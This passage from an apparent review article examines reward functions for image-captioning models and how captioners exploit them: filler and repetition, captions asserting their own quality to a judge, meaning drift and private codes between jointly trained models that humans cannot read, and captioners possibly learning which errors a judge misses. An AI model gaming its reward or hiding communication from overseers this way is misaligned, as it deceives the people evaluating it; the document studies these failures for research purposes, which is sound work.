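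Yu and colleagues expected that incoherent text might earn high rewards, so they added three safeguards. One penalises text that becomes much more probable under the trained system than under the original GPT-2. Another penalises repeated words and phrases. The third, a text-likelihood term, penalises any word whose negative log probability, calculated by a language model without the image, exceeds 70 divided by the length of the text. In a ten-word caption, counting each word as one unit of text, the penalty applies to words with a probability below about 0.1%.

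That threshold should probably catch "motionn" in the middle of a sentence but miss "dog" after "a". A text-likelihood term may even encourage some false captions, because it favours what people usually write, and Rohrbach and colleagues linked hallucination to guessing on that basis.

One of ESPER's mistakes fits this explanation. Given a photograph of a monk holding an umbrella under a clear sky, it wrote blog-style text about walking in the rain. Umbrellas and rain often appear together in text. However, Yu and colleagues do not report the effect of each safeguard separately, so the text-likelihood term may not be the cause.

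ESPER's results also show how much CIDEr depends on style. ESPER scored 78.2 with a GPT-2 first trained on MSCOCO captions, without their images, and 29.1 with the ordinary GPT-2. Both versions used the same kind of CLIP reward.

### Did the captions name the right objects?

Cho and colleagues have a measure for objects, but it counts only the right words. For each phrase that an annotator wrote about the objects in a FineCapEval image, a program calculates

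recall = words of the phrase that appear in the caption ÷ words in the phrase

and averages the results. Object recall was 13.0 after cross-entropy training, 23.1 with the CIDEr reward, 26.4 with CLIPScore and 25.5 with the grammar score added.

This measure does not penalize a caption for naming an object that isn't in the picture. In an invented example, the annotators' phrases are "black cat" and "bed". The caption "a black dog on a bed" gets half of the first phrase and all of the second, for a recall of 75%. "A black cat and a dog on a bed with a lamp" gets 100%, even if the picture contains no dog or lamp. A captioner that cannot tell a cat from a dog would therefore score best by mentioning both.

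Longer captions also have more chances to match. The code in the paper's appendix looks for each word's letters anywhere in the caption, so "car" would count as present in a caption that mentions a carpet. Recall could therefore have risen whether the captions named more false objects, fewer, or the same number. Also measuring precision, the share of named objects that are actually in the image, would help distinguish these cases. Nguyen and colleagues combine precision and recall in their reward.

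The printed captions contain a few likely errors. For a black dog beside a plate of food, the CLIPScore captioner wrote "black black dog with macaroni and macaroni plate with pasta and pasta". Two of the five reference captions mention broccoli, and none mentions pasta. Of the paper's examples, this comes closest to naming the wrong object, although the plate could hold both pasta and broccoli. The CIDEr-trained captioner and the repaired one both wrote only "a plate of food".

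In another photograph, all five reference captions describe a single elephant. The CLIPScore captioner mentioned two adults and a baby, while the repaired captioner mentioned one elephant. The CIDEr-trained captioner mentioned two, so the CLIP reward cannot be the only cause of the overcounting.

SPICE provides some indirect evidence about hallucination across the whole test set, because a false object lowers the score. In Sarto and colleagues' experiments, training on CLIPScore reduced CIDEr from 112.4 to 1.1 but SPICE only from 20.5 to 20.0. With a larger image network, SPICE fell from 22.5 to 20.0. The captions apparently kept much of their correct content despite the padding. But hallucination can increase without lowering SPICE, as it did for Rohrbach and colleagues' TopDown captioner.

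Sarto and colleagues say that training on PAC-S++ produces captions with fewer hallucinations. Their evidence on hallucination tests PAC-S++ as a scorer, where it usually ranks a correct caption above a copy with one wrong noun. They measured similarity, repetition and bad endings for the captioners they trained, but did not count false objects. In the appendix, they acknowledge that a captioner trained on PAC-S++ still miscounts objects and occasionally invents plausible background details. They call these errors relatively rare but give no rate.

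The papers on the grammar score, Self-Cap, PAC-S++ and ESPER do not report CHAIR for their captioners either. Some related work does use CHAIR, but its results do not show how training on ordinary CLIPScore affects the objects a captioner names. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) uses CLIP to guide a model while it generates text, without training the model on the score. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) reports a CHAIR score of 3.9 on the AMBER test, but its reward comes from a CLIP model retrained to detect hallucinations.

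The documented failures of CLIP rewards are mostly repetition and padding. Because of what CLIP learns from its matching task, a captioner trained on CLIPScore is probably more likely to add a small, plausible object than to call a cat a dog. Running CHAIR on these captioners would be a good start, since Sarto and colleagues have released theirs and MSCOCO has the object labels. But CHAIR's object list doesn't include lamps or macaroni, so someone would still need to read a sample of the captions.

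## Captioners rewarded when another network picks the right image

CLIPScore compares a caption only with its own image, so "a dog in a park" can score well even though it fits thousands of photographs. To get more specific captions, some researchers train the captioner with a second network, the listener. The captioner describes an image, and the listener tries to pick that image from several using only the caption. The captioner earns a reward when the listener picks correctly.

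*Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) used an early version of this reward, which favored a caption for matching its own image better than it matched the other images in the training batch. Later results depend heavily on whether the network that picks the image stays fixed or learns alongside the captioner.

### Turning the listener's choice into a reward

The listener computes a similarity s between the caption c and each candidate image. As in CLIP's own training, a softmax over all the candidates turns these similarities into probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of the right image i:

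R(c, i) = log { exp[s(c, i)] ÷ Σⱼ exp[s(c, j)] }

The best possible reward is 0. Some researchers use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

A fixed listener keeps the parameters it had before the game, while a jointly trained listener also learns from each round by raising the probability it assigns to the right image given the caption.

### A constructed example: "dog" for cats

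In this invented game, the candidates are always a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and the captioner writes one word, "cat" or "dog". The listener's initial training has left a small error. It scores "dog" as 0.2 more similar to the cat photograph than to the dog photograph, and "cat" as 0.2 more similar to the dog photograph than to the cat photograph.

The table gives the rewards when the cat photograph is the right answer.

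| Listener | Advantage of the cat photograph, given "dog" | Chance of choosing it, given "dog" | Reward for "dog" | Reward for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint, at the start | 0.2 | 55% | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| joint, later | 1.1 | 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| joint, at the end | 3.0 | 95% | −0.05 | −3.05 |
| fixed, with the English meanings | −3.0 | 5% | −3.05 | −0.05 |

At the start, "dog" earns 0.20 more than "cat", so the captioner becomes slightly more likely to write "dog" for the cat photograph. The listener then trains on more rounds that pair "dog" with that photograph, which increases the photograph's advantage and, in turn, the difference between the two rewards. The same process teaches the captioner to write "cat" for the dog photograph. By the end, the pair succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as a pair that uses both words correctly.

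If the initial error had favoured the English meanings, the same process would have strengthened them. Training on human captions should therefore protect the meanings of common words such as "cat" fairly well, but less well when the words are rare or the images unfamiliar.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this point for a different pair of networks. The first writes an English explanation of a language model's internal activations, and the second reconstructs the activations from that explanation. If the first network swaps the meanings of its words and the second reverses the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same. The two networks could therefore share a private code, though the proof does not show that training will produce one. Denamganaï tested two such pairs, and only one showed signs of a private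 code.

### "Punk" for "child"

The best-documented example of a change in meaning comes from translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation models, one from French to English and the other from English to German. They first trained both on transcribed talks, then on 30,000 image captions that exist in all three languages. In this second stage, they rewarded the French-to-English model with the log probability that the English-to-German model assigned to the correct German caption. They trained the English-to-German model at the same time, and gave neither model the English captions.

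The BLEU score of the German output rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while that of the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", where the reference was "a child sitting on a rock formation". The German output still matched its reference exactly, "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" (a child sits on a rock).

In the development set, this model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the English reference contained "child". Lee and colleagues found nothing in the training data that linked the two words, so the new meaning must have arisen between the models. This closely resembles the constructed example, although the model was translating a sentence rather than captioning a picture.

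Much of the other damage was to grammar. On a set of talks, the first model produced 57% of the determiners (words such as "a" and "the") in the references. This rose to 74% when Lee and colleagues added rewards for fluent English and for matching the image. The difference for nouns was much smaller, 38% against 43%. The model may have missed a noun because it used a synonym or left the object out, so these figures do not show how many nouns changed meaning.

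### Captions that only the listener can use

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied drift in an actual captioner. They used 10,000 clip-art scenes, many with two children called Mike and Jenny, and had the listener choose between two images. They also collected about 400 human choices for each captioner. The table shows the success rates on difficult pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

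| How the captioner learned | Jointly trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| listener reward only, no human captions | 98% | 50% |
| human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| human captions, then listener reward | 82% | 62% |
| the same, with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% |
| human captions and listener reward together | 94% | 71% |
| listener reward used only to choose among captions | 83% | 86% |

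In the third row, the reward rose by 5 points while people's success fell by 16, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen an improvement.

Lazaridou and colleagues describe three kinds of drift, including structural and semantic drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as in "it is camping camping". Semantic drift changes what words refer to, as when a captioner used "tree" to mean the ground in "the tent is in the tree". They don't report how many times this error occurred. The captioner chose from sentences that a frozen model had already written, so the error may be an ordinary mistake by that model, which the reward then selected.

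Pragmatic drift can occur even when every word is correct. In one round, the caption "Mike has a hat" was true of both images. People could only guess which image was intended, but the listener picked the right one. The captioner and listener had apparently come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the images, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

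To isolate this effect, Lazaridou and colleagues let the captioner choose only among captions that people had written for the right image. When training changed only the part that chose the caption, the listener picked the right image 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed the image networks of both captioner and listener, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's accuracy fell to 88%. A check for false objects would miss this problem because all the captions were true.

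### What the remedies cost

A fixed listener prevents the captioner and listener from developing a code together. Lazaridou and colleagues trained theirs on human captions chosen to distinguish the two images, and its success with a captioner predicted people's success well. Directly fine-tuning the captioner with this listener and the drift penalty raised people's success from 69% to 75%, still below the 78% from human captions alone. The captioner that learned from human captions and the listener reward together had reached 94% with its own listener, but a version trained with the fixed listener reached only 80%. Private agreements presumably explain part of this gap, although the two listeners may also differ in ability.

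To keep captions close to ordinary language, Lazaridou and colleagues penalised changes in the captioner's word probabilities. This lowered success with the joint listener by 3 points but raised it with people by 7. Lee and colleagues instead added the English message's log probability under a separate language model to the reward. In another version, they added a score from a fixed network that matched the message with the photograph.

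| Training in the translation game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German-writing model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| both models, no added reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| both, with image matching | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| both, with a language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| both, with a language model and image matching | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Here the added rewards improved the German as well as the English. Freezing the model that wrote the English prevented drift completely, but the German improved less. The language model alone could not preserve meaning, since "a punk sitting on a rock" is good English, and Lee and colleagues still saw some swapped words when they used it. They saw none in the version that also used image matching, which in effect added a fixed listener to the jointly trained one.

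Another remedy is to keep training on human language. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave the human captions ten times more weight, success with the joint listener fell from 94% to 90%, and people's success did not improve (71% and 69%). Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a clearer trade-off in the translation game. A small weight on human translations raised the German score by 11.8 BLEU points but did not stop the English from deteriorating. A weight 50 times larger stopped the drift, but the German scored 3.6 points lower than with the method they proposed.

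Their method uses no further human translations. It copies the model, trains the copy briefly on the game, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's English for a limited number of steps. The idea is that the original will learn the copy's regular patterns more easily than its odd ones. Repeating this raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the quality of the English. However, the method starts from the model's own English, so it offers no obvious way to correct a word that the model already consistently misuses.

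Theory suggests that a model can't reach the highest reward without some drift from human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that loosening any cap on this drift raises the maximum possible reward. Their proof covers text-only models rewarded for correct answers, and they have not yet tested it experimentally. The result concerns the best possible model under each cap. Actual training can fall well short of that, which is how the added rewards in the translation game could improve both languages.

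### More specific captions from a fixed listener

The strongest evidence for the method comes from Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*. They finetuned captioners with the softmax reward above, using an unmodified CLIP model as the listener and 99 randomly chosen wrong images in each round. The finetuning needed no human captions. The table shows results for one type of captioner before and after finetuning.

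| Captioner trained on | Tested on | Right image chosen from 100 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | MSCOCO | 74.2% → 84.8% | 108.6 → 105.4 |
| MSCOCO | Flickr | 65.9% → 79.4% | 41.7 → 44.8 |
| Conceptual Captions | Conceptual Captions | 82.5% → 94.4% | 87.2 → 55.3 |
| Conceptual Captions | MSCOCO | 73.4% → 81.6% | 37.0 → 53.2 |

Conceptual Captions pairs web images with their alt text, which is often vague. The large fall in CIDEr on this dataset mostly reflects a change of style. One caption went from "digital art selected for the #", which matched the reference, to "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Across the test set, the adjectives most typical of the new captions included "red", "green" and "blue", while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical".

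CLIP also chose the images in this test, so the retrieval figures are not independent evidence. Dessì and colleagues therefore asked people to find the right image in each of 500 sets of ten similar images. People succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captions, 47.6% with the new ones and 42.8% with human-written ones. The improvement over the original captions is convincing, but the lead over the human captions is smaller, about 24 sets out of 500, and those captions were not written to tell similar images apart.

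Dessì and colleagues noticed no repetition or ungrammatical text, whereas Cho and colleagues' CLIPScore reward produced captions full of filler. The softmax may help prevent filler, because words that raise a caption's similarity to every candidate image equally do not change the reward. The very small training steps may also have helped.

They report no words that changed meaning, but they also did not count false objects. A successful choice does not guarantee a true caption. In one of their examples, the new caption for a drawing used as an avatar was "a drawing of a bird with a pink nose". The drawing did not show a bird, but the pink nose led a person to the right image. Replacing the network with a human listener would not have caught this error, because the reward would still have been high.

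How much a wrong noun is penalized depends on the other candidate images, as in CLIP's training. If they all show buses, "a dog on a bed" can earn almost the full reward for a photograph of a cat on a bed. The reward drops sharply only if one of them shows a dog on a bed, and random candidates rarely include such a close match.

Dessì and colleagues replaced 10 of the 99 random images with images similar to the right one during training. On MSCOCO, the listener's success rose only from 84.8% to 85.2%, and CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions, success fell from 83.6% to 82.0%. The researchers suspect that the harder game made the captioner exploit quirks of the listener. The tests used random candidates, so they do not show whether the captioner became better at telling similar animals apart.

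The reward also applies to the whole caption, so "bird" gets the same credit as "pink nose". *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses a listener that estimates where a person would look while taking in a description, which helps identify the words that contribute to its choice of image. Rewards based on these estimates produced better descriptions than rewards based only on the final choice.

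## Rewards for long captions: judges, questions and object checks

Recent captioners often write a paragraph or more about each image, and the older scores work poorly on text that long. Even two excellent 150-word descriptions of the same kitchen share few four-word phrases. CIDEr-D's length penalty makes this worse because it depends on the difference in word count, not the ratio. It multiplies the score of a 180-word caption by about 0.000004 if the reference has 150 words.

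CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so scoring a longer caption requires cutting it to about 60 words or using a modified CLIP. Even without that limit, a single vector would have to represent dozens of claims, and one false claim would probably change the vector very little.

Developers have therefore turned to rewards that check a caption's claims, usually with another model. These can penalise a wrong noun more directly than CIDEr does, but each can be exploited in its own way.

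### A model that grades the whole caption

The most direct replacement is to show a vision-language model the image and the caption and ask for a score. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train two captioners on scores from two such judges. Both captioners started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters.

One judge, UnifiedReward, was trained on many captions from datasets for image generators, where captions are usually short and mention only the main objects. It gave higher scores to short captions. The captioner's outputs got shorter on average throughout training, until it wrote only ":description".

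The other judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, which was biased toward long captions. The captioner learned to fill its captions with text that had little to do with the image, sometimes including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. One printed caption describes a survey chart in which 92% of Republicans aged 50 to 64 said a phrase described Donald Trump. The caption gives 51% for that group, a figure from elsewhere in the chart, and then discusses the survey's "possible implications".

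Xing and colleagues compared the captioners by having a language model answer questions about each image from the caption alone. Their own reward, shown in the last row of the table, works in a similar way.

| Reward | Charts (ChartQA) | General images (MMStar) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before reinforcement learning) | 65.6 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
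| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| questions answered from the caption | 80.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

Training with the judge that encouraged padding still raised the average by 2.6 points, so the captions contained more useful information as well as more filler. The question reward's lead is less surprising, because its captioner was trained on something very close to the test.

Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are "fundamentally unreliable". Their results support a narrower claim, since both judges were small and one was the model that the captioner started from. The results show that a judge's bias about length can dominate training and can make captions either longer or shorter.

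### Questions answered from the caption alone

Xing and colleagues' own reward replaces the judge's opinion with an exam. A language model that cannot see the image receives the caption and a multiple-choice question about the image. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers over N draws from that image's questions:

R(c) = (1/N) Σₖ [1 if the model answers question qₖ correctly from caption c, otherwise 0]

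The program shuffles the answer options each time because the language model tends to favour certain options. The trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five tests with one draw per caption and 48.4 with four.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote five questions and answers for each image. Xing and colleagues then had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answer every question four times with the image and four times without it. They kept the questions that the smaller model usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Without this filter, the language model could answer many questions from general knowledge, and a poor caption would receive as much reward as a good one. A captioner trained on the rejected questions scored 1.1 points lower on average.

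The invented cat on the bed shows how much naming the wrong animal lowers this reward. Suppose there are three questions, about the animal, the colour of the bedding and the number of pillows. Each has four options, and the language model picks each option with equal probability when the caption does not help.

| Caption | Reward with all three questions | Reward without the animal question |
|---|---|---|
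| a cat on a bed | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a dog on a white bed with two pillows | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| a cat on a white bed with two pillows | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If none of the questions is about the animal, calling the cat a dog doesn't lower the reward, and training reinforces both detailed captions equally. Even if a question covers the animal, the detailed false caption scores higher than the short true one, because two correct details add more to the reward than naming the animal correctly.

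The captioner does not see the questions, however, so it cannot know which errors will go unpenalized. Over many images, it gets more reward by correctly describing whatever the questions tend to cover. This probably explains why very few questions are enough. One question per image raised the average on the five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. The questions should cover the main animal in a photograph fairly often and a lamp in the corner much less often, and they may never cover an object that is not there.

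The filter also creates a subtler gap, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B is both the filter and the model the captioner starts from. If it consistently mistakes a particular cat for a dog, it gets the animal question wrong and the program discards that question. The reward can teach the captioner to mention things it already recognises, but does little to correct its recognition errors. If the larger model makes the same mistake when it writes the answer key, the question passes the filter with "dog" marked as correct, and the reward favours the wrong animal.

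The captions are nonetheless useful. Xing and colleagues used them to train new vision-language models, which they compared with models trained on an existing dataset's captions of the same images. The new captions raised the average score on 12 tests from 56.7 to 58.7 with one set of images and from 57.1 to 59.9 with another. This is better evidence than the comparison of rewards, because the new models answered questions about images directly. Some of the largest gains were on infographics, where a caption has to report a lot of text and numbers. On GQA, a test that uses everyday photographs, the scores hardly changed (61.4 to 61.7 and 62.5 to 62.3).

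### Longer captions with more room for error

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards based on usefulness can encourage hallucinated or overlong captions. They tested the captioner that Xing and colleagues had released, its base model, and a captioner trained on their own reward.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Question reward | Ye and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
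| questions answered from the caption (CaptionQA) | 70.0 | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| correctness and coverage (DCScore) | 43.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| comparisons with other captions (CapArena) | −34.0 | −50.6 | −3.8 |
| average caption length | 131 | 403 | 175 |

The question reward tripled the length of the captions and made them lose more head-to-head comparisons. The evidence about hallucination is weaker. Ye and colleagues do not report a separate rate of false claims for this captioner, and its DCScore, which accounts for both false and missing claims, went up. The number of false claims could still have increased, since a caption three times as long would contain about three times as many if their share stayed the same.

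The printed captions make this plausible. A person described one photograph as showing a bird on a statue's head, with a stone hand reaching towards it from the left. The question-trained captioner wrote that the hand was wearing gloves and "likely belonging to a gardener". The original model had not mentioned the hand. For a carved pumpkin, the question-trained captioner reported a piece of paper or cardboard with the number 4 on it, "possibly part of a shopping basket". The person's description mentions no such object.

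The answer to a question about what is reaching towards the bird would be "a hand". The caption would earn that point, and it would lose nothing for the gloves and the gardener unless another question covered them. The original model left the hand out, so its caption would probably lose the point. These are only two selected captions, and the original model made mistakes on both photographs too. It wrote that the pumpkin's mouth was not visible, while the person described a big open smile.

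*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the question reward to video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a captioner can write redundant text to improve its chances of covering the answers, and they add a length term to the reward, worth its full value up to 2,048 tokens and nothing beyond 3,072. This prevents extreme padding, but it would not have shortened the typical captions that Ye and colleagues measured, which were far below 2,048 tokens. Yang and colleagues also use two different models to write the questions, which should make a consistent mistake in the answer key less likely.

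### Checking one claim at a time

A much stronger judge does not solve the problem of grading whole captions. In an experiment in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored captions from 0 to 10. The captions came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model already trained to imitate Gemini's captions of two million images. Gemini's instructions were to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length by itself.

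The reward rose quickly and hallucinated claims fell, but the captions became much shorter and left out more important facts. Both changes were larger when the judge had no reference caption to compare with. A developer tracking only the reward and the hallucinations would have seen steady progress. The instructions may have contributed, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims.

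*ClaimDiff-RL* instead splits the same judge's task into smaller decisions. The judge receives the image, the new caption and a reference caption written by Gemini, and lists the points on which the captions differ. It then checks each point against the image and marks one caption, both or neither as correct. False claims have a severity of 3, omissions 2 and style faults 1.

By default, these severities have weights of 1.6, 1.25 and 1. If D is the number of differences, E the total weight of the new caption's errors and E′ that of the reference's errors, there are two versions of the reward:

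captioner-only reward = 1 − E ÷ (1.6 × D)

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E − E′) ÷ (1.6 × D)

If the judge finds no differences, the program gives a neutral reward. Otherwise, a captioner might get the full reward for a caption too vague to contradict anything.

Suppose the new caption for the invented cat photograph says "dog" and omits a book on the bed, while the reference omits the pillows. The fourth difference is only in wording, and both captions are correct there. The table compares the new caption with a version that names the cat correctly and one that still says "dog" but adds four true details missing from the reference. It assumes that the judge counts each of those details as an omission by the reference.

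| New caption | Differences | Captioner-only reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| "cat" | 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "dog", with four more true details | 8 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Naming the wrong animal now lowers the reward by 0.19 in one version and 0.12 in the other. The captioner can more than offset this loss by adding details, which increase D and so make the error count for less. Those details do make the caption more complete, but most readers would probably still prefer the caption that got the animal right.

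The method also depends on the captions disagreeing. If the reference also calls the cat a dog, the judge has no difference to check. This could happen fairly often, since the captioner learned from Gemini's captions and Gemini also wrote the references.

On a public test of detailed captions, the claim-based rewards did better than the whole-caption scores:

| Reward | Naming objects | Counting objects | Average of nine categories |
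|---|---|---|---|
| none (before reinforcement learning) | 81.2 | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| whole caption, with a reference | 79.8 | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| whole caption, without a reference | 74.8 | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| claim by claim, captioner-only | 79.5 | 45.6 | 69.3 |
| claim by claim, relative | 82.8 | 49.8 | 71.5 |

The whole-caption scores hurt counting most, as one would expect if the captioner avoided details it might get wrong. The relative reward encourages more detail, because a caption scores higher when it includes something the reference misses. The captioner-only reward encourages more caution and left the average almost unchanged.

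Changing the severity weights moves errors from one kind to the other. With the relative reward, the average numbers of errors per caption on 160 test images were:

| Weights for style, omission and false claim | Hallucinated claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

No setting is best on both counts, so a developer has to decide how many omissions to accept to avoid one false claim. If the judge gives the whole caption a single score, the judge makes that choice instead. None of these settings comes close to eliminating hallucination. With the middle weights and a further penalty for vague language, the judge found at least one hallucinated claim in 111 of the 160 captions.

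The penalty for vague language addresses another loophole. A captioner that cannot distinguish a cat from a dog can write "possibly a cat" or "a cat or a dog", which is harder to call false. The judge is instructed to treat this as an error when the image is clear. A program also counts phrases such as "might be" and "appears", allows one for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. With this penalty, the captioner used 0.89 such phrases per 100 words, compared with 1.75 without it. The number of hallucinated claims fell only from 1.60 to 1.52, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

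### How far to trust the claim checker

These counts depend on Gemini, which was also the judge during training. Three people checked about 300 of its decisions on the test images and agreed with 87% of them. That is good enough for comparing averages, but a typical caption involves several decisions, so some of its reward may well be wrong.

A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini less on captions written after training. The rank correlation between their counts of hallucinated claims per image was 0.65 for captions from before reinforcement learning, but about 0.45 for those from the two claim-based captioners. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes this to the remaining errors being subtler and harder to judge. Alternatively, the captioners may have learned which errors Gemini tends to miss. Having people look for errors in captions from before and after training, without seeing Gemini's list,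 would help distinguish these explanations.

The reference caption also affects the count. When Gemini checked the same captions without a human reference, it found hallucinations in 77 of them instead of 111, and an average of 0.97 per caption instead of 1.52. Hallucination rates from studies that use different checking procedures are therefore hard to compare.

Ye and colleagues use a different kind of claim check. Their program splits the whole caption into short claims and calculates

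precision = claims that are true and pointable ÷ all claims in the caption

A thing is "pointable" if a person could point to it in the image. A second score measures how many of a reference caption's claims the new caption covers, and a third rates clarity, fluency and coherence. Because the judge checks every claim, it can in principle catch an error that the reference shares. In a caption with 20 claims, calling a cat a dog would lower precision by 5 percentage points.

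They also trained versions with one part of the reward missing. Without the rule about pointing, the captioner filled its captions with commentary, calling a photograph of three stone blocks "a testament to the power of appreciation for the natural world". Remarks like this are hard to prove false, so they can pass as correct claims. DCScore fell from 52.0 to 39.2, below the original model's 43.3.

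Captions again became too long or too short when part of the reward was removed. Without the writing score, their average length grew from 203 to 375. DCScore rose slightly, to 53.4, but the CapArena result fell from −12.0 to −51.0. The full reward counts the writing score only when a caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. When Ye and colleagues removed this condition, average length dropped to 81, shorter than before training, and DCScore fell to 39.0. A captioner that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so precision alone favours short captions, as the whole-caption scores from Gemini did.

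### Putting object hallucination into the reward

Another approach is to reward the captioner directly for naming the right objects. CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are not in the image, seems well suited to this because a program can calculate it from MSCOCO's labels without asking a judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested it as a reward, together with an alternative that also counts missing objects:

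precision = 1 − CHAIRi

recall = objects named correctly ÷ objects in the image

Object Consistency Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The captioner was InstructBLIP, a vision-language model whose language model has 7 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only 20 vectors that it processes before the instruction, plus a small component that the training algorithm needs. They penalised the captioner for moving away from its original word probabilities. The table gives the results on MSCOCO.

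| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9% | 71.3% | 27.1% | 60.9% |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 93.7% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 14.4% |
| Object Consistency Score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

Rewarding a low CHAIRi worked as specified, but the resulting captioner mentioned only about a fifth of the objects. The Object Consistency Score reduced hallucination nearly as much and kept recall almost unchanged. The paper reports a reduction in hallucination of up to 41%, but that figure is in percentage points. In its main comparison, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, a relative drop of about 70%.

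The formula handles the invented cat and dog better than CIDEr does, but it still has a loophole. If the photograph contains a cat and a bed, the possible captions score as follows:

| Listed objects in the caption | 1 − CHAIRi | Recall | Object Consistency Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, bed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat, dog, bed | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| bed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| dog, bed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

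With 1 − CHAIRi alone, a captioner gets the best expected score by leaving out an uncertain animal. With the Object Consistency Score, naming the animal scores better on average than omitting it if the name has more than a one in three chance of being right. If a cat and a dog are equally likely, naming one scores 0.75 on average and naming both scores 0.80, so the caption with the highest expected score is certain to contain a false animal. Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether their captioner named both animals in such cases, but its high precision suggests that this was not common.

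The reward also needs a correct list of the objects in each image. For images without human labels, Nguyen and colleagues tried lists from two object detectors. CHAIRs fell to 25.5% with the weaker detector and 22.3% with the stronger one, compared with 17.8% for human labels. Detectors make it easy to apply the method to new images, but if a detector labels a cat as a dog, the reward counts "dog" as correct and "cat" as a hallucination.

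### Objects outside the list

Inventing a lamp changes neither precision nor recall, because lamps are not among MSCOCO's 80 classes. The reward also doesn't measure colours, numbers or positions. For one photograph, InstructBLIP described a pair of zebras playfully fighting, while the trained captioner described several zebras, some standing on top of each other and others running around. Both captions get the same reward, whichever is more accurate, because zebras are the only objects from the 80 classes that either one names.

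Training might still reduce other hallucinations if the captioner becomes more cautious in general. One printed pair of captions, for a photograph of a skier, fits this idea. InstructBLIP invented snow-covered trees and a chairlift, neither of which is on the list, and the trained captioner left both out. Average caption length also fell from 110 to 81 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to removing redundant or hallucinated details, but on MSCOCO they did not count hallucinations outside the list.

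They did use a broader measure on Visual Genome, whose images are more densely labelled. A language model picks out the objects in each caption, including kinds that MSCOCO does not cover. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 72.0% to 43.0%, and the share of objects that were hallucinated fell from 22.3% to 15.6%. These reductions are substantial but proportionally much smaller than those on MSCOCO. The broader list of objects may be only part of the reason, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

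Using CHAIR in the reward also makes it less useful as a test. On MSCOCO, the same 80 classes and the same human labels determined both the reward and the final score. So a low CHAIRi shows that training achieved its target, and the recall figure rules out the simplest way of cheating, but these results don't show whether the captioner hallucinates less in general. The Visual Genome test has a similar weakness because the reward there also followed the test's method of listing objects.

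In the runs with detectors, the test is slightly more independent of the reward, because the captioner trained on the detectors' labels and CHAIR used the human ones. The large improvement in those runs makes it unlikely that the captioner only learned quirks of the human labels. But the detectors recognise the same 80 classes, so even these runs don't test for invented objects outside those classes, such as lamps. A broader measure such as Petryk and colleagues' ALOHa, kept out of the reward, would test the MSCOCO captioner better.

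## What reading the captions catches and what it misses

People found many of the failures in the earlier sections by looking at an image and reading its caption. A reader can tell without a metric that "motion stance ear stance" is a bad caption for a photograph of elephants. A developer can do this deliberately as a qualitative check, in which a person reads captions beside their images and records what is wrong. The check takes little effort, but its value depends on which captions the person reads, how many, and what the person can see.

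### A procedure for reading captions

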